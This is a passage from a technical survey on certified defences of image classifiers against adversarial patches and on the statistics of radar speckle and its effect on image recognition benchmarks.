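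In the fastest version, the first part is a transformer that restricts attention to seven vertical strips, each 32 pixels wide. A 32-pixel patch touches at most two of them, so each mask has to hide up to two sevenths of the features. With 49 square regions instead of strips, the patch touches at most four, or 8% of the features. The squares raise certified accuracy slightly, from 44.2% to 46.8%, but lower clean accuracy from 78.3% to 71.3% because each region contains less context.

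The next table gives results on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the image, with speeds measured on one graphics card. PatchCleanser's figures are slightly lower than its 2022 figures because the network had no extra training data.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (vision transformer) | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| Derandomized smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 |
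| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust version | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCleanser, faster version | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCURE, most robust version | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
| PatchCURE, intermediate version | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| PatchCURE, fastest version | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |

PatchCURE's main contribution is therefore speed. Its fastest version is about 90 times as fast as the most robust version of PatchCleanser and almost as fast as a network with no defence, and it still certifies 44.2% of the images.

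Better training can raise certified accuracy without changing the proof, which only requires the classifier to classify masked images correctly. Xiang and colleagues had trained PatchCleanser's classifiers on images with two squares blanked out at random. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) instead find the mask that most increases the classifier's loss, keep it in place and search for the worst second mask. They start with a few large masks and then try only the smaller ones in the same area, which takes 26 predictions per training image instead of 666. Against a 3% patch on ImageNet, this training raised a vision transformer's certified accuracy from 58.1% to 62.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.1% to 82.0%.

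*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gain, to 75.5% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image, with 84.5% clean accuracy. It uses only one round of masks, placed so that at least six of them hide the patch wherever it is. If the classifier's labels for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly six times, CertMask outputs that label. Otherwise, it outputs the most common one.

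The theorems in *CertMask* prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that this voting rule finds the right label. Suppose six masks hide the patch and give the right label, and one other mask also gives it. The right label now has seven votes instead of six. If the patch turns all the remaining votes to the same wrong label, no label has exactly six votes and the wrong one wins. This could easily happen, because a mask that hides most of a patch will often weaken it enough to restore the right label. The 75.5% should not count as certified accuracy unless someone proves that the rule works. It is close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues obtained for detection, which also takes only one round.

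CertMask's speed advantage is also doubtful. Lyu and colleagues stress that its number of predictions grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of the number of masks. But for 48-pixel masks and a 32-pixel patch, their formula gives 1,176 masks, while PatchCleanser needs at most 666 predictions with 36 masks. If CertMask's results are excluded, the certified accuracy of these defences on ImageNet has stayed only a little above 60% since 2022.

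Certificates now extend to images that need several labels, such as a street scene with a car, a dog and a bicycle. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob and Xiang, 2025) treats each possible label as a separate yes-or-no question and applies an existing certified defence to each. It also gives a tighter guarantee against single-patch attacks, because a patch in one place may not be able to attack every label at that label's weakest position. On two standard collections of everyday scenes, MS-COCO and PASCAL VOC, it reports non-trivial certified robustness and high performance on unpatched images, with PatchCleanser as the underlying defence.

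### When a mask hides the symbol on a traffic sign

PatchCleanser works well on images that remain recognisable with two squares missing. On CIFAR-10, Xiang and colleagues certified 89.1% of images against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. Traffic signs are harder, because the difference between two signs may be a single digit in the middle.

In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (November 2026), Saxena, Verma and colleagues applied PatchCleanser to 43 types of German traffic sign. They used a small CNN on 32 by 32 images, with the same 36 masks as in the example above, and a ResNet-50 on 128 by 128 images, with masks scaled in proportion. After ordinary training, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of images with the small CNN and 4.8% with the ResNet-50.

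The position of the mask explains most of this failure. The small CNN's error rate was about 3% with a single mask near the border, but between 50% and 59% with any one of the four masks over the centre. Those masks hide the digits, and without digits, signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. One wrong prediction out of 666 invalidates the proof, and PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test.

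Saxena and colleagues then trained the same networks only on masked signs. They drew the masks in pairs from PatchCleanser's own set, and half of the time they took one of the two from the 16 positions nearest the centre. The defence stayed the same, so its proof still applied. For the attacks in the next table, they optimised a patch for each image against the undefended network.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy with defence | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack, no defence | Accuracy under attack, with defence |
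|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small CNN, masked signs | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, masked signs | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

With ordinary training, PatchCleanser slightly reduced accuracy under attack, because its masks caused mistakes. The small CNN still classified 72.8% of the attacked signs correctly, although PatchCleanser could certify only 1.7%. A low certified accuracy can therefore mean that the proof is weak for this kind of image, not that an attacker will nearly always succeed. But the attacks in this test did not take the defence into account, so a better attack could lower the 72.8%.

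Masked training produced a large gain in the traffic-sign study, but the gain would be smaller over PatchCleanser as published. The study's comparison was with ordinary networks that had no masked training, whereas Xiang and colleagues had already trained their classifiers on images with random squares blanked out. On ImageNet, Saha and colleagues found that drawing masks at random from PatchCleanser's own set worked about as well as random squares. Some of the improvement on traffic signs may therefore come from masking in general and not from the choice of masks. The focus on the centre probably helps with signs, but the study doesn't test it separately.

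Saxena and colleagues used 2,000 of the 12,630 test images, trained each network once and pasted all the patches in digitally. No training can make a sign certifiable if two masks hide everything that distinguishes it from another sign.

### Images that may already contain a patch

All the certified accuracies so far come from clean test images with known labels. The proof shows that the output will still be right if someone adds a patch to such an image. When a camera is in use, however, the image may already contain a patch, and nobody has supplied the label.

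If a patch has fooled the classifier, a user can't certify such an image by comparing the 666 masked predictions with the unmasked prediction instead of the true label. If the clean image met PatchCleanser's condition, the mask that hides the patch restores the right label, which differs from the unmasked prediction. PatchCleanser still outputs the right label but cannot certify it.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) solves this problem with more masks. The proof uses the fact that if a patch turns a clean image into the one the camera receives, another patch over the same pixels can turn it back. So if no single patch could change the output for the received image, the output for the clean image must be the same. This is difficult to prove because the proof must also cover images with two patches, which can result from adding a patch to the received image.

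MRCert chooses its output as follows:

1. If every pair of masks gives the same label as the unmasked image, output that label.
2. Otherwise, look for one mask whose label stays the same under any two further masks, and output that label.
3. Otherwise, look for two masks whose joint label stays the same under any two further masks, and output that label.
4. Otherwise, output the unmasked label.

An image that gets its label from step 2 receives a certificate if its label under some mask A, say "stop", stays the same when any three further masks are added. If the received image is then changed within any one patch-sized area, some mask B hides the change. (If A already hides it, any other mask can serve as B.) With A and B in place, the changed image is identical to the received one, so its label is "stop", even under two further masks.

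Steps 1 to 3 accept a label only if it stays the same when A and B are added, so the only label they can accept is "stop". If steps 1 and 2 find nothing, step 3 succeeds because A and B are a suitable pair. MRCert therefore outputs "stop" for every such change, including the one that restores the clean image. For images that get their label from step 1, a similar proof works if the label stays the same under any three masks.

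Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, or 0.5% of the area. The undefended vision transformer mislabelled about 427 of them. MRCert gave the right label with a certificate for 35.1% of those, or about 150. PatchCURE, which uses PatchCleanser's double masking, certified none of them. Across all 500 images, PatchCURE was slightly more accurate, with 67.6% labelled correctly against MRCert's 62.4%. With patches of 32 by 32 pixels, MRCert certified 24.8% of the mislabelled images, and its overall accuracy fell further behind PatchCURE's, at 49.0% against 62.2%.

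The 35.1% comes from one attack, so it is not a lower bound for all attacks. To get a lower bound, Zhou and colleagues counted the clean images that the classifier labels correctly under any four masks. For these images, MRCert outputs the right label with a certificate wherever the patch is and whatever it looks like. On ImageNet, 38.7% of images met this condition for a 16-pixel patch and 15.6% for a 32-pixel patch. MRCert's clean accuracy was 81.3%. A voting-based method that can also certify patched images had a clean accuracy of 71.4% and lower bounds of 30.5% and 12.1%.

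A certificate from MRCert shows that a patch has not changed the classifier's output, but the output may still be wrong. If the classifier mistakes a clean picture of a wolf for a dog, MRCert may certify "dog". The certificate assumes that the image contains at most one patch, within the size limit.

### What the proofs assume and what they cost

The defender has to choose a maximum patch size in advance, and the proof does not cover larger patches. In the 32-pixel example, a patch 6 pixels wide could cover columns 4 to 9. The first mask ends at column 8 and the second starts at column 5, so neither hides the whole patch. If a traffic sign 60 cm wide fills the frame, the permitted 5 pixels correspond to a sticker about 9 cm wide. A defender can allow for larger patches by using larger masks, but this lowers certified accuracy.

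The masks are square, so they hide a patch of any shape that fits inside the permitted square. A long, thin patch of the same area may not fit. Xiang and colleagues needed masks of six different shapes to allow for every rectangle covering up to 1% of the image. Certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for a 1% square. The adversarial ring that Ji and colleagues put around the edge of traffic signs is harder still, because any single rectangular mask that hid it would also hide the sign.

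Splitting the patch in two also makes certification harder. PatchCleanser needs two masks in each round to hide two patches, and the proof requires the classifier to give the right label under any four masks. With 36 masks to choose from, that means checking up to 66,711 combinations for each image, instead of 666 for one patch. Xiang and colleagues certified 45.8% of 500 ImageNet images against two patches of 1% each, and 63.2% against a single patch of 2%. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, neither PatchCURE nor the rival voting method could certify any image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels.

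Every proof in this section also assumes that the patch doesn't change any pixels outside it. This is true when a researcher pastes a patch into an image file. In a photograph, blur and the camera's processing can spread the patch slightly past its edges, and the patch can cause white balance to shift the colours of the whole picture. Slightly larger masks could cover the spreading, but not a change to the whole picture. Noise that would have been there without the patch doesn't invalidate the proofs, though it may reduce the number of images that meet their conditions.

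The other main drawback is the computation required. In the 2022 tests, PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per image with 36 masks. With fewer and larger masks it took 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%. Certifying the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set with MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. PatchCleanser usually needs 36 predictions for a clean image but may need up to 666 when the labels differ, so an attacker who cannot change the output may still be able to slow the system down.

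## Where does speckle come from, and how is it modelled?

Unlike a patch, speckle comes from the imaging system itself. Goodman (2020) recalls in *Speckle phenomena in optics* that researchers noticed it in the early 1960s, when they shone the first commercial continuous lasers on paper or a laboratory wall. The laser lit the spot almost evenly, but it looked grainy, with strong contrast between bright and dark specks. In a Stanford technical report, *Statistical Properties of Laser Sparkle Patterns*, Goodman (1963) worked out the basic statistics, which also apply to radar.

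### Echoes that add and cancel

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms images by combining the echoes it records along a flight path. The smallest area of ground it can distinguish from its neighbours is called a resolution cell. In a wheat field, a cell a few metres wide contains thousands of stalks, leaves and clods of earth. Each returns a weak echo, and the radar receives only the sum.

The sum depends on how the echoes line up. Many radar satellites use a wavelength of about 5.5 cm. Moving a stalk 1.4 cm further away would add half a wavelength to its echo's round trip, so an echo that had strengthened the total would now weaken it. Distances within the cell vary by many wavelengths, so each echo's phase, meaning its position in its cycle, is effectively random.

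A complex number can represent an echo, with the echo's strength as its length and the phase as its angle. For $N$ echoes with strengths $a_n$ and phases $\phi_n$, the sum is

$$u + iv = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n e^{i\phi_n}$$

where the factor in front keeps the total from growing with $N$. The standard model assumes that the echoes are independent and that every phase is equally likely. Photoniques (2021), a French optics magazine, describes such waves as being "as random as possible".

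If $N$ is large and no single echo dominates, $u$ and $v$ each follow a bell curve, by the central limit theorem. Both have mean zero, because each echo is as likely to lower them as to raise them. They are also independent and have the same variance, written $R/2$. The probability density at the point $(u, v)$ is then proportional to $e^{-(u^2+v^2)/R}$. This density depends only on the distance from the origin, and its integral outside a circle of radius $r$ around the origin is $e^{-r^2/R}$.

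The intensity $I$ is the squared length of the sum, $u^2 + v^2$, so

$$P(I > t) = e^{-t/R}$$

This is the exponential distribution, with mean $R$. Its standard deviation is also $R$, so the noise is as strong as the signal. Values near zero are the most likely, and about 5% of pixels exceed three times the mean. Even a perfectly uniform wheat field therefore appears as many dark pixels with scattered bright ones.

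The approximation needs only a modest number of echoes. For $N$ equally strong echoes, the standard deviation of the intensity is $\sqrt{1 - 1/N}$ times its mean, or 0.71 times the mean for two echoes and 0.95 times for ten.

### Averaging several looks

Radar operators reduce speckle by averaging several independent measurements, called looks, of the same ground. They have to average intensities, because adding the waves before squaring would produce another sum of random echoes, whose intensity has the same exponential distribution.

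The average of $L$ independent exponential values follows a gamma distribution. As Deledalle, Denis and colleagues (2017), in *MuLoG, or How to apply Gaussian denoisers to multi-channel SAR speckle reduction?*, write it, the standard model is

$$I = R * S, \qquad p(S) = \frac{L^L}{\Gamma(L)} S^{L-1} e^{-LS}$$

Here $R$ is the underlying reflectivity, $S$ is the speckle and $\Gamma(L)$ is the gamma function, which equals $(L-1)!$ when $L$ is a whole number. $S$ has mean 1 and variance $1/L$. This is the speckle equation from the first section, with $R$ as the clean image $x$ and $S$ as the random factor $s$.

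For a whole number of looks, the chance that a pixel falls below a fraction $c$ of its true intensity is

$$P(S < c) = 1 - e^{-Lc} \sum_{k=0}^{L-1} \frac{(Lc)^k}{k!}$$

With one look and $c = 0.5$, this is $1 - e^{-0.5}$, or 39%. With four looks it is $1 - e^{-2}(1 + 2 + 2 + 4/3)$, or 14%.

| Looks | Standard deviation of $S$ | Below half the true intensity | Above twice the true intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
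| 1 | 1 | 39% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 14% | 4% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.07% |

In a single-look image of 224 by 224 pixels, nearly 20,000 of the 50,176 pixels have less than half of their true intensity.

The simplest way to get more looks is to average neighbouring pixels. Averaging blocks of 2 by 2 gives up to four looks, but a boat that covered 10 by 4 pixels now covers 5 by 2. Another method splits the radar's frequency band into parts and forms a coarser image from each. According to *Deep Learning Methods For Synthetic Aperture Radar Image Despeckling* (Fracastoro, Magli and colleagues, 2020), both methods lose resolution in proportion to $L$. Averaging images from different dates keeps the resolution, but the scene has to stay the same. According to *Deep Learning for SAR Image Despeckling* (Lattari, Gonzalez Leon and colleagues, 2019), the two Sentinel-1 satellites cover much of the Earth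 every six days. Four images would then span 18 days, which is long enough for ships to leave and crops to grow.

The number of looks can also be a fraction, because nearby pixels are often not fully independent. In an area of uniform reflectivity, we can estimate it as the squared mean intensity divided by the variance. A field with mean intensity 200 and standard deviation 80 has 6.25 effective looks.

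### Amplitude and grain

Some SAR images store the amplitude, which is the square root of the intensity. The multiplicative model still holds, but Lattari and colleagues note that the factor now follows the Nakagami distribution. At one look, this is the Rayleigh distribution, whose standard deviation is 0.52 times its mean, compared with 1 for intensity. The same data therefore look about half as noisy in an amplitude image, so a noise level is hard to interpret unless the paper states which kind of image it refers to.

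Neither distribution describes how speckle values in neighbouring pixels are related. SAR processing applies a filter to stop very bright reflectors from leaking into nearby cells, and Fracastoro and colleagues point out that this filter also makes neighbouring speckle values similar. This produces a visible grain, often more than one pixel wide.

Grain makes speckle harder to average away. If the pixels are independent, averaging a 6 by 6 block reduces the standard deviation to a sixth. If each group of four neighbours has nearly the same value, the block contains only about nine independent values, and averaging reduces the standard deviation only to a third.

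To simulate grain, *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, 2026) draws random complex numbers from a bell curve, smooths them across the image and then squares their magnitudes to get intensities. The smoothed values still follow a bell curve, so each pixel's intensity keeps its exponential distribution. Smoothing after squaring would instead average the intensities, as extra looks do.

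### What the logarithm does

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log I = \log R + \log S$$

Taking the logarithm of the image makes the speckle additive, with the same spread in dark and bright areas. This makes it easier to handle, so some speckle filters work on the logarithm.

However, the resulting noise, $\log S$, does not follow a bell curve with mean zero. At one look, its mean is about −0.58 and its variance is about 1.64. If we average the logarithms over a uniform field and convert back, the result is $e^{-0.58}$, or 56%, of the true intensity. Singh and Krishna give the shift as −2.51 decibels (dB), where 10 dB is a factor of ten in intensity. Software that works on the logarithm has to correct this bias.

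Taking the logarithm also reverses the skew of the noise, replacing the long tail of bright values with a long tail of dark ones. In a single-look image, about 1% of pixels have less than 1% of their true intensity, and another 1% have more than 4.6 times their true intensity. On a logarithmic scale, the dark pixels lie at least 4.0 below the mean of the noise, and the bright pixels lie at least 2.1 above it.

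More looks make the distribution more symmetrical. At four looks, its mean is −0.13 and its variance is 0.28. Fracastoro and colleagues compared the exact distributions with bell curves of the same mean and variance and found a reasonable match at four looks, but not at one.

### The simplified noise in vision benchmarks

Tests of ordinary image classifiers usually use a simpler model. YAMLE, a machine-learning toolkit that adapts the original code of the benchmark from Hendrycks and Dietterich, computes speckle as

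$$x' = \operatorname{clip}(x + x * n,\ 0,\ 1)$$

where $n$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and "clip" limits the result to the valid range. For photographs more than 64 pixels wide, $\sigma$ rises from 0.15 to 0.6 over five levels of severity. For pictures of 32 pixels or less, it rises from 0.06 to 0.2.

Real speckle has a variance of $1/L$, so we can convert these values into looks. For large photographs, the mildest level has the same variance as a 44-look intensity image, and the harshest has the same variance as a 2.8-look image. For small pictures, even the harshest level matches 25 looks. All of these levels are much weaker than the speckle in a single-look intensity image, where $\sigma$ is 1. But the harshest level for large photographs is slightly stronger than the speckle in a single-look amplitude image, which has a relative standard deviation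 of 0.52.

The distribution also has a different shape. The next table compares the harshest benchmark noise, before clipping at the upper limit, with gamma speckle of the same variance and with single-look speckle.

| Share of pixels | Benchmark noise, $\sigma = 0.6$ | Gamma speckle, 2.8 looks | Gamma speckle, one look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below half the true value | 20% | 20% | 39% |
| Set to exactly zero | 4.8% | 0% | 0% |
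| Above three times the true value | 0.04% | 0.8% | 5% |

With the same variance, the two models halve the brightness of the same number of pixels, but they differ in their extreme values. The bell curve produces negative factors, which clipping turns into fully black pixels, and very few of the bright outliers typical of radar images.

Clipping removes most of the bright outliers that remain. At brightness 0.8 and $\sigma = 0.6$, about a third of pixels exceed 1, and the software sets them to 1. The average brightness falls from 0.80 to about 0.70, so the corruption also darkens bright parts of the image. Real speckle leaves the average unchanged, at least until someone converts the data to a limited range.

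The benchmark also draws a separate random number for each colour channel of each pixel, which gives fine coloured noise without the wider grain of radar speckle. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025), a study of how networks separate classes internally, uses the same multiplicative formula but doesn't give $\sigma$ for speckle, so readers can't convert its result into looks.

Replacing Gaussian noise with gamma noise would correct the skew, but a photograph with added speckle would still differ from a radar image. Fracastoro and colleagues added single-look speckle to an aerial photograph of a German town and compared it with a real SAR image of the same place. The simulated image lacked radar shadows and the bright lines that walls produce when they reflect the radar twice. The grain in the fields was also visibly different.

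Singh and Krishna provide some evidence that networks respond to the skew. In SARMAE, a vision transformer trained on many radar images to fill in hidden parts of a picture, they found 38 neurons (single numbers inside the network) that responded selectively to speckle. They showed the network artificial noise with the same mean and spread in decibels as speckle, but with a symmetrical distribution or with the tail on the bright side. With fine grain, 37 of the 38 neurons responded more strongly to the true speckle distribution, even after its values were rearranged to match the layout of another pattern. With coarser grain, the arrangement of the values mattered more.

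A network can thus respond differently to two equally strong kinds of noise. When Singh and Krishna gave 36 of these neurons the values they would have had on a clean image, the network reconstructed the scene slightly less well, so the experiment doesn't show that the skew causes errors.

### Where the gamma model fails

The exponential and gamma distributions assume many echoes of comparable strength. A steel corner on a building or ship can break this assumption, because flat surfaces at right angles send the wave straight back to the radar. Fracastoro and colleagues describe the returned intensity as extremely large and free of speckle.

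Most real cells lie between this extreme and the wheat field. Suppose a cell contains one steady reflector plus ordinary speckle, and the reflector alone would give $q$ times the average speckle intensity. The standard deviation of the total intensity, divided by its mean, is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{1 + 2q}}{1 + q}$$

When a pixel contains one strong, steady reflector, the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean intensity depends on $q$, the reflector's power divided by the mean power of the surrounding speckle. The ratio is 1 without the reflector, 0.42 for $q = 10$ and 0.14 for $q = 100$. Single-look gamma noise always has a ratio of 1, so if a researcher applies it to every pixel of a simulated harbour, the ships get far too much noise. This matters for recognition because ships and vehicles are often the objects a radar classifier has to identify.

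A cell may also contain only a few strong reflectors. Two equal reflectors produce an intensity between zero and four times that of one alone. Values near these two ends are the most likely, so the distribution is far from exponential.

Smooth surfaces are another exception, because their echoes have similar phases and mostly reinforce each other. Speckle is then only a small variation around a strong signal. In Goodman's example of 100 equal echoes whose phases have a standard deviation of one radian (57 degrees), his formulas give an intensity with a standard deviation of about 15% of its mean.

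Some scenes have more variation than the gamma model allows. If the number of scatterers or the reflectivity changes from cell to cell, as it can on a rough sea, speckle multiplies a signal that is itself random. If the reflectivity's standard deviation equals its mean, the variance of the intensity at one look is three times the squared mean, rather than equal to the squared mean as it would be for uniform reflectivity. A model that treats the sea as uniform would underestimate the number of very bright pixels, some of which could look like small boats.

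Ultrasound speckle also comes from many small echoes, here from tissue. The raw signal can therefore follow the same statistics, but the displayed image usually doesn't. Scanners commonly take the logarithm of the amplitude so that faint tissue and bright boundaries both remain visible, and then smooth the image or sharpen its edges. If 60 dB of signal fills a scale from 0 to 255, the logarithm alone gives single-look speckle a standard deviation of about 24 grey levels in both dark and bright tissue. Multiplying a finished ultrasound image by gamma noise would therefore add too much noise to bright tissue and too little to dark tissue. The smoothing changes the distribution again, so an accurate model has to include the scanner's processing.

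### When speckle is the signal

A speckle pattern is a fixed result of where the scatterers are, on a scale that the image cannot resolve. The pattern repeats if the scatterers, the wavelength and the viewing direction stay the same, so it isn't random in the way that electronic noise is. Speckle can therefore contain useful information, even though it is called noise.

Engineers use speckle to measure small changes. *Speckle phenomena in optics* describes how to measure how far a surface has shifted by comparing its speckle patterns from before and after the movement. *Physical properties of speckles* (1978) already described speckle as carrying information about roughness, displacement and strain. Radar interferometry similarly compares the phases of two SAR images. At a wavelength of 5.5 cm, ground that sinks 1 cm farther from the radar changes the phase of its echo by about 131 degrees.

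Using speckle to identify a material seems harder, because the exponential distribution is the same for every rough surface. Once the phases are fully random, wheat, gravel and cardboard differ at a single pixel only in their mean brightness. Any other information has to come from departures from the standard model or from the spatial pattern. A surface whose height varies by much less than the wavelength produces weaker speckle, so the contrast depends on roughness. Light that scatters inside a translucent material can also produce a different grain from light that reflects off the surface.

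SensiCut, a sensing system for laser cutters, identifies the sheet in the machine from images of the speckle that a laser produces on its surface. In *Structural Preservation Governs Data Augmentation in Deep Learning-Based Laser Speckle Material Classification*, Salem and Diab (2026) used 39,609 of these images to train and test two CNNs that tell 30 materials apart. They cropped the images instead of resizing them, because resizing would have altered the grain. Networks trained on blurred images did very badly, which supports the idea that the fine pattern carries much of the information.

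Fracastoro and colleagues acknowledge that speckle carries information about roughness and is therefore not strictly noise, but they consider this irrelevant for most uses of SAR. That is reasonable when the label depends on the scene's reflectivity, as it does for a map of fields and forests. For SensiCut, the label depends on the surface that produced the speckle, so removing the speckle would remove the information needed to classify it. Salem and Diab's test doesn't show how well classification from speckle works on new sheets, because the images came from 59 physical samples and each sample appeared in both the training and the test set. The networks may partly have learned to recognise those particular pieces.

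## How much does speckle harm image recognition?

A researcher needs the same image with and without speckle to measure the harm directly. This is easy with ordinary photographs, which have no speckle until software adds it. Radar images contain speckle from the start, so tests on them are closer to real use but harder to interpret.

### Photographs with simulated speckle

ImageNet-C, the benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, contains damaged copies of ImageNet's test photographs. It has 15 types of corruption in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), each at five levels of severity. Some types are harder than others, so the benchmark compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate for corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

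$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

ResNet-50's error rate is 80% of AlexNet's under Gaussian noise and averages 76.7% of AlexNet's over the 15 corruption types. But ResNet-50 also makes far fewer errors on clean photographs, 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. A second measure subtracts each network's clean error rate before comparing them. ResNet-50 scores 105% on this measure, so corruption reduces its accuracy slightly more than it reduces AlexNet's.

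Speckle doesn't count towards either score because it is one of four extra corruption types kept separate from the main 15. *BIRD* (2025) trains networks to withstand the main corruptions, transfers that robustness to other networks, and finally tests those networks on the four extra types.

*SwordBench* (2026) includes all 19 corruption types in a test of CLIP. Only Gaussian noise and shot noise (the random variation in how much light a sensor collects) did consistent damage across several networks at severity 4, so speckle was apparently less harmful or less predictable. The test leaves out severity 5 because corruption at that level often hides the object. Severity 5 is also the level at which the speckle is closest to that in radar images.

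In December 2025, Athreya and Rosen reported separate figures for speckle on CIFAR-10:

| Noise added | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 96.0% |
| Speckle | 59.0% | 94.5% |
| Gaussian | 63.0% | 91.5% |
| Uniform | 76.0% | 93.0% |
| Shot | 10.0% | 89.5% |
| Black and white specks on 10% of pixels | 10.0% | 62.0% |

The large difference under speckle comes from a test of only 200 images, 20 from each class. The transformer's loss of 1.5 percentage points is three images, which could be chance, since its accuracy on ten different draws of 200 clean images ranged from 95.0% to 98.0%. The ResNet's loss is too large to be chance, since the margin of error on 59.0% is about seven points.

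The strength of the speckle is unknown, because the paper gives $\sigma = 0.1$ for Gaussian noise only. Another experiment in the paper suggests that the noise was mild for the transformer. On CIFAR-10-C, the small-picture version of the benchmark, the same transformer's accuracy under Gaussian noise was 88.7% at the lowest severity and 68.3% at the highest. The 91.5% in the table is close to the lowest-severity result. If the speckle was similarly mild, the 94.5% accuracy is weak evidence of how the transformer would cope with strong speckle.

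The ResNet may also be a poor representative of CNNs. It scored exactly 10% under two kinds of noise, the same score a network would get by giving every image the same label, since the ten classes are equally common. Even its accuracy on clean images is below the 94.85% of the smaller ResNet-18 that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested. The two networks in the table were also trained differently. The transformer had learned from ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet, before seeing 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, while the ResNet's final training used 15,000.

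A network's earlier training can greatly affect how much accuracy it loses to noise. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) compares copies of the same transformer design, ViT-B/16, that started from different training and then learned to recognise types of car. Its figures are for noise in general, not speckle specifically. With noise, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 83.4% for the copy that started from ImageNet-21k, from 81.8% to 65.9% for one that started from ordinary ImageNet, and from 78.7% to 43.6% for one that started from MetaCLIP, which was trained on images with captions. Athreya and Rosen's transformer had the kind of earlier training that did best here, so its advantage over the ResNet can't be credited to attention alone.

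### Vehicles and ships on radar

Networks can do very well on radar images, which are naturally speckled. The usual test of radar recognition is MSTAR, a US military collection of images of ten kinds of vehicle. The standard version has 2,747 training images and 2,426 test images, and the two sets were taken from slightly different heights. Deep networks now get about 99% of the test images right.

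That figure may overstate how well they recognise vehicles through speckle. According to *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (November 2026), the ground around each vehicle in MSTAR helps identify its class, and earlier studies found that a network trained on the background alone does better than chance. A network can therefore score well even where speckle obscures the vehicle, by relying partly on the background.

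Ships are harder. Lin and colleagues (2026), in *FSCE*, compared networks on MSTAR and on two collections of satellite images, each with four types of cargo ship and tanker. These are some of the results:

| Network | Type | MSTAR | OpenSARShip | FUSARShip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | CNN | 94.8% | 75.7% | 84.0% |
| Inception v3 | CNN | 96.5% | 74.3% | 85.0% |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | CNN | 99.4% | 50.5% | 86.4% |
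| RoPE-ViT | Transformer | 94.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% |
| Twins-B | Transformer | 81.9% | 76.2% | 85.4% |

Neither family is consistently better. Twins-B is the worst of the five models on MSTAR and the best on OpenSARShip. On OpenSARShip, ConvNeXt-v2 does hardly better than always answering "bulk carrier", the label of 43% of the images. The ship tests are small, with about 420 images in OpenSARShip and 200 in FUSARShip, so most of the differences between models on ships are within the margin of error.

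Lin and colleagues' results give little support to their argument that networks designed for photographs do worse on ships because they lack a way to handle speckle. Twins-B, one of the two networks they name, came within about one test image of the network they designed to suppress speckle on OpenSARShip. Resolution is at least as likely a cause. In the coarser of OpenSARShip's two formats, a resolution cell measures 20 by 22 m, so a 200 m ship is only about ten cells long. Nobody varied the speckle in this comparison, so it can't separate the effect of speckle from that of resolution.

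### How the loss grows with speckle

The gamma model sets an upper limit on any classifier's accuracy. Suppose a program must decide which of two equally common uniform fields a patch of ground belongs to, when one field reflects twice as strongly as the other. Its best rule is to average the available intensities and choose the brighter field if the average exceeds $2 \ln 2 \approx 1.39$ times the darker field's true intensity. With a single one-look pixel, the darker field exceeds this threshold 25% of the time and the brighter field falls below it 50% of the time, so the best possible accuracy is 62.5%.

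| Independent intensities averaged | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 4 | 75.1% |
| 16 | 91.5% |
| 100 | 99.97% |

The intensities may come from several looks at one pixel or from several pixels in one look. A single-look image of a large field therefore contains plenty of information, but a network can use it only if it has learned to combine pixels over a wide area. For a boat a few pixels across, the information may be missing. Grain makes this worse because neighbouring pixels are no longer independent.

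Measured curves are harder to find in radar research. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) notes that MSTAR noise tests typically add Gaussian noise, and it does the same. Unlike speckle, this added noise is equally strong in dark and bright areas. *Synthetic Aperture Radar Image Change Detection via Siamese Adaptive Fusion Network* (2021) instead multiplies its images by random factors. Its task is to detect changes between two radar images, and performance deteriorated rapidly as the noise grew. The images were already speckled, so the test measures the effect of additional speckle.

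In *Defect Detection in Magnetic Systems Using U-Net and Statistical Measures*, Knapman, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of speckle over a wide range. They simulated a magnetic film with small defects, recorded 100 frames of its changing magnetisation and multiplied every frame by random noise. A CNN then had to outline the defects from a map of how much each pixel had varied over time. They measured its accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by the sum of their sizes.

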